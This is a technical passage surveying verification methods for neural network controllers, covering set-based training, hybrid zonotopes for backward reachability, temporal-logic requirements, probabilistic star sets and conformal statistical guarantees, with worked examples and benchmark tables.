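If a layer receives a centre c_in and generators G_in, and the gradients at its output are c′ and G′, the gradient for its weight matrix is

c′c_inᵀ + G′G_inᵀ.

Ordinary training uses only the first term, computed for a single point. At the output, the gradient of the size term with respect to each generator is a positive multiple of that generator. A step against the gradient therefore shortens all the generators in proportion and moves every point of the output set towards the centre.

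A network with a single weight w shows what the size term does. Let y = wx with w > 0, and let the input x = 1 have the correct answer 1. The output zonotope has centre w and generator εw. With half the squared error as the ordinary loss, the total is

(1 − τ)(w − 1)²/2 + τw,

which is smallest at w = 1 − τ/(1 − τ) for τ up to 1/2. With τ = 0 the network gives the correct answer. With τ = 0.1, w is about 0.89, so the output range is 11 percent narrower and the answer is 11 percent too low. The size term penalises a steep response to the input, and some accuracy is lost in exchange.

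In a larger network, G also contains the generators that unstable neurons add. Training therefore reduces both the verifier's approximation error and the true range of outputs.

### Results on images

Koller and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers. They counted an image as verified if one zonotope pass, without any splitting, proved that no allowed change to its pixels would change a correct classification. The table gives averages over the best three of five training runs, in percent:

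| Training method | Digits: correct | Digits: verified | CIFAR-10: correct | CIFAR-10: verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES (adversarial inputs) | 99.4 | 0 | 83.0 | 0 |
| IBP (intervals) | 97.8 | 95.6 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| SABR (smaller intervals) | 97.9 | 92.8 | 54.2 | 40.0 |
| Set-based | 98.8 | 95.9 | 63.9 | 37.8 |

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, set-based training lost much less accuracy than the interval methods did, for a similar share of verified images. It failed on the harder TinyImageNet, where the single pass verified only 0.02 percent of the images, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the interval methods.

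A larger size term does not always help. On the digits, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 89.4 to 94.0 percent and lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 97.6 percent. At τ = 0.3, both figures were lower than at 0.1.

### From images to controllers

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to control. Reinforcement learning has no correct commands to compare the controller's output with, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the future reward, and the gradient of that estimate is used to update the controller's weights. The method applies this gradient to the centre of the command zonotope and a size penalty to its generators. The penalty is the logarithm of the zonotope's width, so halving a narrow set lowers it by the same amount as halving a wide one. In one version only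 the controller works with sets, while in another the critic does too, and the penalty can include the spread of its estimates.

The experiments used controllers with 64 and 32 ReLU neurons and five training runs per method. The box around each state represented sensor error, and CORA computed the worst total reward that the error could cause. The set-trained controllers remained verifiable with up to nine times more sensor error than the others. Adversarial training made controllers more robust against the attack used in training, but their guaranteed reward was no better than after ordinary training.

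On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the version with sets only in the controller was the most robust, but it flew more slowly and reached its target later. Such controllers can perform worse than standard ones when there is little or no sensor error.

Set-based training also takes longer. Ten episodes of the navigation task took 2.4 seconds with ordinary training, 4.4 with sets in the controller and 12.4 with sets in both networks. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, ordinary training took 45 seconds and training with sets in the controller took 344. No available tool could compute reachable sets for that robot, so the evidence for its robustness comes from simulated attacks. Set-based training does not guarantee safety, so the finished controller still needs verifying.

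Later papers use sets in training in other ways. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller to steer through precomputed sets of safe states, with statistical guarantees instead of a proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies set-based training to barrier certificates, which are functions that separate a system's reachable states from the unsafe ones.

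### The navigation results in 2026

| Tool | Standard controller | Pieces | Set-trained controller | Pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 411.6 s | recursive | 2.3 s | no split reported |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 640 | 22.5 s | 25 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | | 7.6 s | no split reported |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result reported | | 32.6 s | 225 |

In the 2025 competition, NNV verified the set-trained controller in 405 seconds after cutting the starting set, but could not verify the standard one.

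CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the standard controller is safe too, so on this task set-based training reduced the computation needed for the proof but did not change the result.

The speedup from set-based training depends on the tool. CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller than on the standard one, while CROWN-Reach was only six times faster. CROWN-Reach needed 26 times as many pieces for the standard controller, which suggests a larger speedup. However, the competition server has a 64-core processor, so the 25 pieces for the set-trained controller probably left much of it idle. CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA on the standard controller but ten times slower on the set-trained one. CORA may benefit more because the training shrinks zonotopes, which are closely related to the sets CORA uses. The same research group developed the training method and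 CORA.

### What one pair of controllers cannot show

Reinforcement learning depends on random choices, so two controllers trained by the same method can behave differently. With only one controller of each kind, part of the difference in running time could be due to chance. The set-trained controller might also take a path farther from the obstacle, so that even a loose enclosure could be enough for a proof.

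The benchmark also does not measure any loss of driving performance from training for verification. Both controllers meet the requirement, and the competition does not compare how smoothly or efficiently they drive. The benchmark does not include sensor errors or disturbances, so responding weakly to its position puts a controller at little disadvantage. On a real robot, a weak response could leave errors uncorrected.

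Wendl and colleagues report a similar comparison, but it is probably not independent evidence. Their times for CROWN-Reach, 130.1 and 20.7 seconds, are within a second of the tool's times in the 2025 competition, which suggests that they used the same two controllers. The paper's appendix describes a slightly different task, with a smaller second hidden layer, a single starting state and a horizon of eight seconds. The paper's opening figure shows a standard controller hitting the obstacle, but CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the standard controller in the table, so the figure and the table must involve different controllers or conditions.

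A better test would be to train several controllers with each method and record their distance from the obstacle and the number of unstable neurons along each path. That would show how much of the saving comes from smaller enclosures and how much from safer paths.

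## A double integrator: hybrid zonotopes and backward analysis

Splitting at a neuron or in the starting set leaves a verifier with a list of separate sets. A hybrid zonotope represents all of them in one formula, using binary weights to select among the pieces. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, used these sets to work backwards through a control loop from a forbidden region to every state that leads into it.

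Their main test system is a double integrator, a mass that a limited force pushes along a line. With position p, velocity v and force u, one step changes the state to

p⁺ = p + v + u/2,  v⁺ = v + u.

The controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 ReLU neurons and imitates a controller that plans several steps ahead. Two more neurons keep the force between −1 and 1, because the expression

max(0, 2 − max(0, 1 − u)) − 1

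equals u inside those limits and the nearer limit outside them.

The mass starts at a position between −1.25 and 0.25 with a velocity between 0.4 and 0.6. For five steps it must stay out of the region where the position is between 4.5 and 5 and the velocity is between −0.25 and 0.25. The force limits alone do not ensure this, so safety depends on which forces the network applies. For example, forces of 1, 0, −0.8 and −0.8 would take the mass from position 0.25 and velocity 0.6 to rest at 4.55, inside that region.

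### Weights that act as switches

A hybrid zonotope is a set of the form

{c + Σ αᵢgᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, βⱼ = −1 or 1, Aα + Bβ = d}.

The continuous weights αᵢ lie between −1 and 1 inclusive, the binary weights βⱼ are either −1 or 1, and together they must satisfy the linear equations Aα + Bβ = d. Fixing every binary weight leaves a constrained zonotope, which is a polytope. A hybrid zonotope with m binary weights is therefore a union of up to 2^m polytopes, which can have gaps between them.

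The graph of one unstable ReLU neuron is a union of two line segments. If the neuron's input z ranges over [−2, 2], one segment runs from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, give an encoding with four continuous weights and one binary weight. For this range it is

z = 1 − α₁ − α₂ − β,  y = 1 − α₂,

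α₁ + α₃ + β = 1,  α₂ + α₄ − β = 1.

- If β = 1, the last equation becomes α₂ + α₄ = 2, so both weights must be 1. Then y = 0 and z = −1 − α₁, which covers [−2, 0].
- If β = −1, the equation before it forces α₁ to be 1. Then z and y both equal 1 − α₂, which covers [0, 2].

The weights α₃ and α₄ only turn inequalities into equations. For example, α₁ + α₃ + β = 1 amounts to α₁ ≥ −β, because α₃ cannot exceed 1.

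Letting β take every value from −1 to 1 fills in the triangle between the two segments, which is the triangle the star relaxation uses. A verifier can therefore relax a neuron by changing one weight from binary to continuous.

### One set for the whole network

To pass a hybrid zonotope through a layer, the algorithm adds each unstable neuron's weights and equations to the set, plus one equation that makes z equal to the neuron's actual input. In total, each unstable neuron adds four continuous weights, one binary weight and three equations, while stable neurons add none.

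The earlier two-neuron example becomes a set with 10 continuous weights, two binary weights and six equations. The four settings of the binary weights give the four stars of the exact analysis. For a network with five inputs and 300 unstable neurons, the set has 1,205 continuous weights, 300 binary weights and 900 equations. Explicit splitting could produce 2³⁰⁰ stars for the same network.

The set's description grows linearly because the algorithm never copies the set. An earlier method, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), cut the set in two at an unstable neuron and formed the union of the halves. Each half repeated the original set's full description, so the description could grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

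The compact description does not show which of the 2^m polytopes are nonempty. Even testing whether the whole set is empty requires a mixed-integer linear program, with the binary weights as its integer variables. The program drops the limits on the continuous weights and minimises the largest of their absolute values. The set is nonempty exactly when the equations have a solution and this minimum is at most 1. Finding the range of a coordinate takes two mixed-integer linear programs, whereas a star needs two ordinary linear programs.

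Solvers for these programs typically use branch and bound, fixing one binary weight at a time, much as nnenum fixes the sign of one neuron at a time. The worst case is still exponential, but the search now runs in a commercial solver that specialists have tuned for decades.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 12 hidden neurons to imitate a damped pendulum and computed the states that reach a target in five steps. The resulting set has 60 binary weights, which allow about 10¹⁸ settings, but only 31 of these satisfy the equations and give a polytope.

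Building the sets for 50 steps took 0.9 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for an earlier method. The comparison favours hybrid zonotopes because the earlier method computes the polytopes one by one, which a hybrid zonotope leaves to whoever uses the set.

### From the target back to the states

The backward reachable set of a target contains every state, within a chosen region, from which the system is in the target after a given number of steps. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the algorithm finds the one-step set as follows:

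1. Compute the network's graph over the region, which is the set of all pairs (x, u) in which u is the command for x.
2. Keep only the pairs that lead into the target. To do this, add the target's weights and equations, and one more equation per state variable that makes Ax + Bu equal to a point of the target.
3. Delete the rows for u from the centre and the generators. This projects the set onto the states.

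The result is the target for the next round. The algorithm does not need to invert the network or the plant, so it also works when several states lead to the same successor.

In the one-variable loop x⁺ = x + u, the overreacting controller u = −2·max(0, x) gives x⁺ = −|x|. The states that enter [−0.6, −0.5] in one step are those in [−0.6, −0.5] or [0.5, 0.6]. A hybrid zonotope can represent both intervals exactly with one binary weight. Any convex set containing both would also contain 0, which is a fixed point of the loop and so never reaches [−0.6, −0.5].

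Forward analysis finds where a given set of starting states can lead. Backward analysis finds all the states that can lead to an unsafe region, including states outside the starting set. Exact stars can also trace a violation to its source, but only within the starting set. Backward sets are reusable, because checking a different starting set only requires intersecting it with the backward set. Backward analysis is therefore suitable for finding rare failures, as in Bak and Tran's search for near-collisions under ACAS Xu.

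Zhang and Xu (2026) state in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that forward analysis is usually better for proving safety from one small starting set. Backward analysis has to cover the whole region where dangerous states might lie, and more neurons are unstable there. For the double integrator, this region spans −40 to 40 in both position and velocity, so its area is more than 20,000 times that of the starting set.

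When the target is a goal rather than a hazard, the backward set should be under-approximated, because an over-approximation can include states that miss the goal. Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems*, therefore compute under-approximations, which contain only states that can reach the goal, and use them to choose control sequences. Xu and colleagues also used under-approximated sets to train a tracking controller.

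### Five steps of the double integrator

In this test, Zhang and colleagues used a larger encoding, with six continuous weights, one binary weight and five equations for every hidden neuron, stable or not. Their formulas give the following sizes when the two neurons that limit the force are included:

| Set | Continuous weights | Binary weights | Equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph of the controller | 104 | 17 | 85 |
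| Backward set, one step | 106 | 17 | 87 |
| Backward set, five steps | 522 | 85 | 435 |

Building all five backward sets took 0.007 seconds, little more than the time needed to fill in the matrices. The solver Gurobi then took 0.56 seconds to show that none of them intersects the starting set, so the mass does not enter the forbidden region at any of the five steps. The last set has 2⁸⁵ possible settings of its binary weights, so Gurobi must have ruled out nearly all of them in large groups.

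Two earlier methods that relax the network and enclose the backward sets in boxes raised a false alarm on the same problem. Their boxes overlapped the starting set, although the exact sets did not.

### Limiting the number of switches

If the solver takes too long, a verifier can make all the binary weights continuous, which leaves only linear programs. Zhang and colleagues call the result the tightest convex relaxation, which is true for one neuron but not for a network, as the two-neuron example showed for the star relaxation.

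The relaxed set also depends on the input range assumed for each neuron. The double integrator encoding used −400 to 400 for every neuron. An overly wide range does not change the exact set, but it enlarges the triangles in the relaxed one.

Later papers look for settings in between. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) reduces the network by optimisation and uses the neurons' activation patterns to simplify the sets. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) also applies network reduction, to convolutional networks that process images.

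The 2026 paper's algorithm lets the user limit the number of binary weights. It estimates each neuron's input range [l, u] and gives every unstable neuron a score of −lu/2, the area of its triangle. A neuron with the range [−2, 2] scores 2, while one with [−0.1, 3] scores 0.15. The highest-scoring neurons, across all layers and time steps, keep their binary weights, and the others get triangles. Raising the limit never enlarges the set, and the result is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons.

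A weakness of the score is that it leaves out how strongly a neuron affects the outputs, which Ladner and Althoff's score for polynomial zonotopes includes. Zhang and Xu note that the same algorithm could use other scores.

### Curved plants in flat pieces

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent a nonlinear plant exactly. In the paper on nonlinear plants, Zhang and colleagues enclose the plant's graph in a union of polytopes and then proceed as in the linear case. Their example is a Duffing oscillator, whose equations contain the cube of the position. With ten breakpoints, nine polytopes enclose the cubic curve, which adds nine binary weights per step.

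The first enclosure is loose because it has to cover the whole region of states. The algorithm therefore computes the backward sets once, puts a box around each, and encloses the curve again over the smaller box. Nine pieces then cover a shorter stretch of the curve, so the error shrinks while the number of weights stays the same. In the example, one refinement removed most of the removable error, and further rounds gave no visible improvement.

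In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to forward analysis. They break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables, enclose each one separately, and combine the enclosures with the network's graph. This gives a set of all pairs (x, x⁺) that the closed loop allows, which they build once and reuse at every step.

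For a pendulum with 20 hidden neurons in its controller, this set has 184 continuous weights, 63 binary weights and 117 equations. Each forward step took 5 milliseconds, but finding the ranges of both state variables over 15 steps took 34 seconds, and drawing the sets took 7,378 seconds (about two hours).

Each step adds the same number of weights to the set, so Siefert and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one every three steps. In a comparison on a pendulum whose controller has 50 hidden neurons, these replacements took more than 96 percent of the running time. The table covers one second of motion, and the large starting set spans an angle five times as wide as the small one.

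| Tool | Small starting set | Large starting set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 312 s | 2,377 s |
| CORA | under 1 s | enclosure blew up |
| JuliaReach | under 1 s | enclosure blew up |
| POLAR | under 1 s | stopped after 7 steps |
| NNV | 2,086 s | enclosure blew up |

Hybrid zonotopes were the only method to handle the large set in one piece. The other tools ran with the settings that had worked for the small set, and Siefert and colleagues found no better ones. But NNV succeeded once they split the large set into 160 parts. If CORA also needed 160 parts, at about half a second each, it would finish in 80 seconds, around 30 times faster than the hybrid zonotopes. On a problem with only two state variables, splitting the starting set is probably the better choice.

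Hybrid zonotopes have a clearer advantage when the system itself involves discrete choices. On the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, Siefert and colleagues let the pilot choose any permitted acceleration instead of following a fixed rule. They encoded these choices, the advisories and the networks in one set with 842 binary weights. They first showed that only four of the nine advisories can occur in the relevant states, which let them leave out five networks. Building the set took 2.8 seconds, and finding a violation took another 0.8.

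### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network also uses values that its neurons computed at earlier steps, so its output depends on past inputs. One way to verify it is to join a copy of the network for each time step into one large ordinary network, but this soon becomes unwieldy. Zhang and Xu instead carry the neurons' values forward as hybrid zonotopes. Sets that come from the same starting state share their weights, so the algorithm does not combine a neuron's past value from one trajectory with a present value from another.

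For each time t, the algorithm produces the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is a starting state and x_t is the state it leads to. The forward reachable set contains every x_t paired with an x₁ in the starting set, and the backward reachable set contains every x₁ paired with an x_t in the target set.

The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four units replaces the carts' equations, and another with eight units is the controller. Nine neurons are unstable by the fifth state. The exact set of pairs then has 40 continuous weights, nine binary weights and 27 equations. Limiting the set to two binary weights raises the number of continuous weights to 47, and it still has 27 equations. Nine binary weights have only 512 combinations, which a program could check one by one, so the example does not test whether the method scales. The guarantees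 apply to the network that imitates the carts, which may differ from the carts themselves.

Zhang and Xu then choose an unsafe region and compute all the starting states that lead into it. To describe the unsafe runs, they combine this set with the sets of states reached at each later step. The combination treats the steps as independent, so it also contains sequences that join states from different runs. To get a real counterexample, one has to pick a starting state from the backward set and simulate from it.

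## Braking and cruise control under temporal and probabilistic requirements

The braking and cruise-control studies above used requirements that forbid certain states at every step. Many traffic rules are less strict. When another car cuts in, a driver is allowed to be too close to it for a moment, provided the gap soon opens again. Whether a small gap is acceptable depends on what happens next, so no fixed region of safe states can express the rule.

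*Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Fainekos, 2024) gives a similar example from driver assistance. If the lead car is moving faster than 10 km/h and its distance is between two given limits, the following car must be able to keep a safe distance for the next three seconds.

### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic builds such rules from conditions on single states, for example g < d, where g is the gap and d is the required distance. For a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_K, it uses three main operators:

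- Always: □[a,b] φ is true at step t if φ is true at every step from t + a to t + b.
- Eventually: ◇[a,b] φ is true at step t if φ is true at one or more of those steps.
- Until: φ U[a,b] ψ is true at step t if ψ is true at some step s between t + a and t + b, and φ is true at every step from t to s − 1.

The rule that a short gap must recover within three steps becomes

□[0,K] (g < d → ◇[1,3] g ≥ d).

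The gap may still be too short at step K, so the analysis has to continue to step K + 3.

For the braking system, a natural requirement is

(distance > 0) U[0,K] (speed ≤ 0.1),

which means that the car must almost stop before it can reach the obstacle. The 60-step proof described earlier left this open, and settling it would take a much longer analysis, since the car needed 128 steps to stop in simulation.

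### One trajectory, one choice of weights

Checking a formula against each reachable set separately can fail to prove a true formula, even when every set is exact. Let x be the error in the gap, negative when the car is too close, and suppose the controller overcorrects so that x⁺ = −x. The error starts in [−1, 1], and the requirement is that x ≥ 0 at step 0 or step 1. Every trajectory satisfies this because a negative error becomes positive after one step. But the reachable set is [−1, 1] at both steps, so the sets alone do not rule out a trajectory that stays at −0.5. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues point out in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that even exact sequences of sets can contain trajectories the system cannot follow.

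When x₀ = α and x₁ = −α, stars with shared weights rule out a violation because it would require α and −α to both be negative, which is impossible.

In the exact analysis of a linear loop, every star at the last step comes from a chain of earlier stars, one per step, with the same weights α. Each α that satisfies the last star's predicate therefore determines a whole trajectory, x_k = c_k + V_kα. A linear condition on the state at step k becomes a linear inequality on α, as with a half-space cut, so a temporal formula becomes a set of these inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

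A linear program can combine conditions with "and" but not with "or", so the tool StarV rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives that each contain only "and", then inserts the stars of each chain. For the recovery rule, violations are easier to list than ways to comply. A trajectory violates the rule if, for some t from 0 to K, the gap is too short at steps t, t + 1, t + 2 and t + 3. This gives K + 1 alternatives with four inequalities each. A trajectory complies if, for every t, the gap is long enough at one or more of those four steps, which gives up to 4^(K+1) combinations. For K = 10, there are 11 alternatives for violation and up to about 4.2 million for compliance.

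NNV's faster method, with one new box per step, breaks these chains and so cannot check a formula in this way.

### Probabilistic stars

If some starting states violate a requirement, it helps to know how likely they are. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) describes a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, as a star set whose weights follow a normal distribution truncated to the predicate. Affine maps and splits do not change the distribution of the starting weights. The weights that violate a requirement form one or more polytopes, and the probability of a violation is the probability mass inside them.

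For example, suppose another car has cut in, and let x be the gap minus the required distance, in metres. At the start

x₀ = −3 + 2α,

where α has a standard normal distribution truncated to [−3, 3]. The controller tries to restore a margin of one metre, and each step closes half of what is missing:

x⁺ = x + max(0, 1 − x)/2.

The neuron splits the star at x = 1, or α = 2. Where α ≥ 2, the margin is already large enough and x stays the same. Where α ≤ 2, the next states are

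x₁ = α − 1,  x₂ = α/2,  x₃ = α/4 + 1/2,  x₄ = α/8 + 3/4.

The recovery rule fails at step 0 if x₀ to x₃ are all negative, which requires α < 1.5, α < 1, α < 0 and α < −2. The last condition implies the others. The rule cannot fail at a later step, because x₄ and all later states are positive. The violating polytope is therefore the interval from −3 to −2.

The standard normal distribution has a mass of 0.0214 on this interval. Truncating the distribution to [−3, 3] divides that mass by 0.9973, giving a violation probability of 0.0215. The StarV paper appears to calculate its figures without this division and to treat states outside the starting box as unexamined. In the example, those states have a total probability of 0.0027, so the violation probability over all possible starting states lies between 0.0214 and 0.0241.

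A table of the normal distribution gives the probability when there is only one weight, but with several weights the probability mass of a polytope generally has no closed formula, so a program has to estimate it numerically. An "exact" result from StarV includes every star but can still contain a small numerical error.

The alternatives in a formula can also overlap. A car that is too close for five steps in a row violates the recovery rule at two different values of t, and adding the two probabilities would count it twice. For two polytopes S₁ and S₂, the correct sum is

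P(S₁) + P(S₂) − P(S₁ ∩ S₂).

With n polytopes, the corresponding formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or 2,047 for the 11 alternatives above. The largest single probability is a quick lower bound, which Tran also gives, and the sum of the probabilities is an upper bound. Adding probabilities across chains causes no double counting, because exact splitting assigns each starting state to only one chain, apart from boundaries with zero probability.

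### Discarding unlikely stars

StarV can save time by discarding every star whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The violations in the remaining stars give a lower bound on the probability of violation. The discarded stars might consist entirely of violations, so adding their total probability to the lower bound gives an upper bound.

In the example, the star with α ≥ 2 has a mass of 0.0214. A threshold of 0.03 discards it in the first step, and the result becomes a range from 0.0214 to 0.0428. The lower bound is exact because the discarded star contains no violations, but the algorithm cannot determine this.

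Tran and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.00001 on the ACAS Xu networks:

| Requirement and network | Method | Output stars | Violation probability | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ2, N₁₆ | exact | 376,352 | 0.0000091 | 1,287 s |
| | filtered | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.054 | 228 s |
| φ3, N₁₇ | exact | 500 | 0.98657 | 7.5 s |
| | filtered | 190 | 0.98497 to 0.98531 | 6.6 s |
| φ4, N₁₉ | exact | 471 | 0.98924 | 7.2 s |
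| | filtered | 142 | 0.98924 | 5.4 s |

On N₁₆, filtering made the analysis almost six times faster, but the upper bound was about 6,000 times the exact probability. The threshold was poorly suited to this case because it exceeded the total probability of all violations. A lower threshold would give a tighter range but discard fewer stars.

The result for N₁₇ must contain an error, because the exact probability lies above the filtered upper bound. The numerical estimates may not be accurate to all the printed digits, or the program may not have counted all the discarded mass.

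In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter compute lower and upper bounds on the probability and refine them step by step, without choosing a threshold in advance. The user can stop when the range is narrow enough.

### Cruise control in StarV

ProbStar Temporal Logic, or ProbStarTL, combines these probabilities with temporal formulas. Tran applies it to the cruise-control system with the formula

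◇[0,T] (g ≤ d ∧ □[0,5] g ≤ d),

where d is the usual speed-dependent safe distance. The formula describes unsafe behaviour, so a low probability is good. It is true if, at some step up to T, the gap is too short and stays too short for the next five steps. (Tran's wording, "if two cars are in unsafe distance, the unsafe condition always remains", describes a different formula, which would also be true if the cars were never too close.)

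The reported probability is about 3.4 in a billion for T = 10, 1.9 percent for T = 20 and 1.2 percent for T = 30. For the same system and starting set, the probability cannot fall between T = 20 and T = 30, because any trajectory that satisfies the formula within 20 steps also satisfies it within 30. The two calculations may have used different settings, or one may be wrong.

In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues check a different requirement, taken from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023). The neurosymbolic method turns the formula into part of a neural network. This works because "and" and "or" correspond to minimum and maximum, which can both be computed with a ReLU, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). The combined network outputs a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula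 and larger if it does so by a wider margin. An ordinary network verifier can then find the range of this value.

Both methods analysed a controller with five layers of 20 neurons:

| Steps | StarV: probability | Time | Neurosymbolic: robustness | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 s |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 s |
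| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 s |

StarV was 8 to 15 times faster because it does not have to analyse one large network that contains all the steps.

StarV's result of 0.9512 is probably the total probability of the starting box, and doesn't mean that the car breaks the rule in about 5 percent of runs. In the competition's version of the system, four starting values are uncertain, namely the positions and speeds of the two cars. The chance that four independent normal variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means is 0.98758⁴, or 0.9512. If so, every starting state in the box satisfies the rule, and the missing 5 percent lies outside the box. The neurosymbolic results support this reading, since the robustness is always positive. A worst-case proof would have been just as informative here.

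Tran and colleagues also say that StarV can analyse emergency braking systems in this way, but the StarV paper reports no braking probabilities.

StarV's probabilistic analysis of control loops requires a linear plant and a piecewise linear network. Adding air drag to the cruise-control model would make the plant nonlinear, and the weights that violate the formula would then generally not form polytopes. The analysis also checks the formula only at discrete time steps.

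### Temporal formulas on CORA's reachable sets

CORA can handle nonlinear plants and all instants between samples. Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, use its reachable sets to check signal temporal logic, which has the same operators but works in continuous time. They give each condition one of four values at each time:

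- true, if every state in the set satisfies the condition
- false, if no state in the set satisfies it
- unknown, if the set contains both kinds of state
- inconclusive, if CORA has not yet computed the set for that time

The algorithm updates the value of the whole formula while CORA is running and stops as soon as the answer is final. Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 per second, and the requirement is that x exceeds 1 at some time in the first five seconds. After about 1.7 seconds even the slowest trajectory has passed 1, so CORA doesn't need to compute the rest.

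The algorithm can prove "eventually" only if there is a time at which every state in the set satisfies the condition. It therefore cannot prove the requirement in the example where x⁺ = −x, because both sets contain negative and positive values. Splitting the starting set solves this. Trajectories from [0, 1] satisfy the condition at step 0, and trajectories from [−1, 0] satisfy it at step 1, so the requirement holds on both branches.

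CORA's polynomial zonotopes can keep factors from the starting set, much as stars keep their weights. This could let a program follow individual trajectories without splitting, but Lercher and Althoff's algorithm evaluates each set separately, so it works with many kinds of sets.

An "unknown" verdict can also result from a loose enclosure. One test required a bouncing ball to start falling within 0.1 seconds and keep falling until it was less than a centimetre above the ground. The algorithm returned "unknown" with time steps of 0.01 seconds and proved the requirement with steps of 0.002 seconds. The earlier algorithm by Roehm and colleagues returned "false" for the sets computed with the longer steps, because it does not distinguish a failed proof from a violation.

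In *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026) record which sets make a formula uncertain and recompute only those. In their example, this was seven times faster than refining without that information.

They also obtain probabilities for nonlinear systems. If a set of parameter values has probability c, and a reachability analysis proves the formula for all of them, the formula holds with probability at least c. For a car with a neural network controller and random errors in steering and throttle, they proved that the formula holds with probability at least 0.853. Random simulations gave an estimate of about 0.98. The gap may be due to loose reachable sets or to the choice of parameters, since the proof used only one set of values around the mean. Combining several sets of parameter values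 could raise the bound.

### NNV 3.0 and the conformal method

Stars and polynomial zonotopes both require a detailed analysis of the network, which may take too long if the network is very large. NNV 3.0, released in 2026, offers a statistical alternative. According to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, it also supports video and graph networks and can analyse errors in a network's weights. Such errors can arise when a controller's hardware rounds the weights.

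The statistical method comes from a 2025 paper by Navid Hashemi and colleagues at the NeurIPS conference. They developed it for networks that label every pixel of an image, which can have more than two million outputs. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes the main steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for the inputs and train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate the large network on them.
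2. Compute the surrogate's output set with stars.
3. Draw new random inputs, run both networks on each, and record the difference between their outputs.
4. Choose an error margin that covers all but a chosen number of the recorded differences.
5. Enlarge the surrogate's output set by this margin.

Conformal inference, the statistical technique behind step 4, does not assume a particular type of distribution. VeriVITAL's example uses 100,000 samples and sets the margin to the second-largest error among them, so only one sample has an error above the margin. If more than 1 in 10,000 inputs had errors that large, one would expect more than ten in the sample, and the chance of drawing at most one would be about 0.0005. The method therefore guarantees, with at least 99.95 percent confidence, that the enlarged set contains the large network's output for more than 99.99 percent of inputs.

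A poor surrogate does not invalidate this guarantee. It only leads to larger errors and therefore a larger output set.

If the enlarged set contains no unsafe outputs, the result differs from the other two kinds of guarantee as follows:

| Method | What it establishes | Input distribution | Needs the network's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case proof | no allowed input causes a violation | none | yes |
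| ProbStar | the probability of a violation, or bounds on it | normal, truncated | yes |
| Conformal method | with 99.95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs cause a violation | any that can be sampled | no |

For the ACAS Xu network N₁₆, a worst-case analysis shows that requirement φ2 does not hold, and StarV gives the violations a probability of about 9 in a million. The conformal method could produce an output set with no violations. This would not contradict its guarantee, because the violating inputs are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

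The 99.95 percent confidence refers to the random choice of samples, not to the probability that the network is safe. If one repeated the whole procedure many times, at most about 1 in 2,000 repetitions would produce a margin that covers too few inputs. The guarantee does not protect against an adversary who deliberately chooses an input outside the covered 99.99 percent.

If the method were applied at each of 50 steps in a control loop, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, these probabilities could add up to as much as 0.5 percent per run. Even this bound assumes that the samples for each step follow the distribution of states at that step, which depends on all the earlier commands. Sampling complete runs instead of single network evaluations would avoid both problems. *pacSTL* (2025) combines statistical guarantees of this kind with temporal logic, using reachable sets estimated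 from data.

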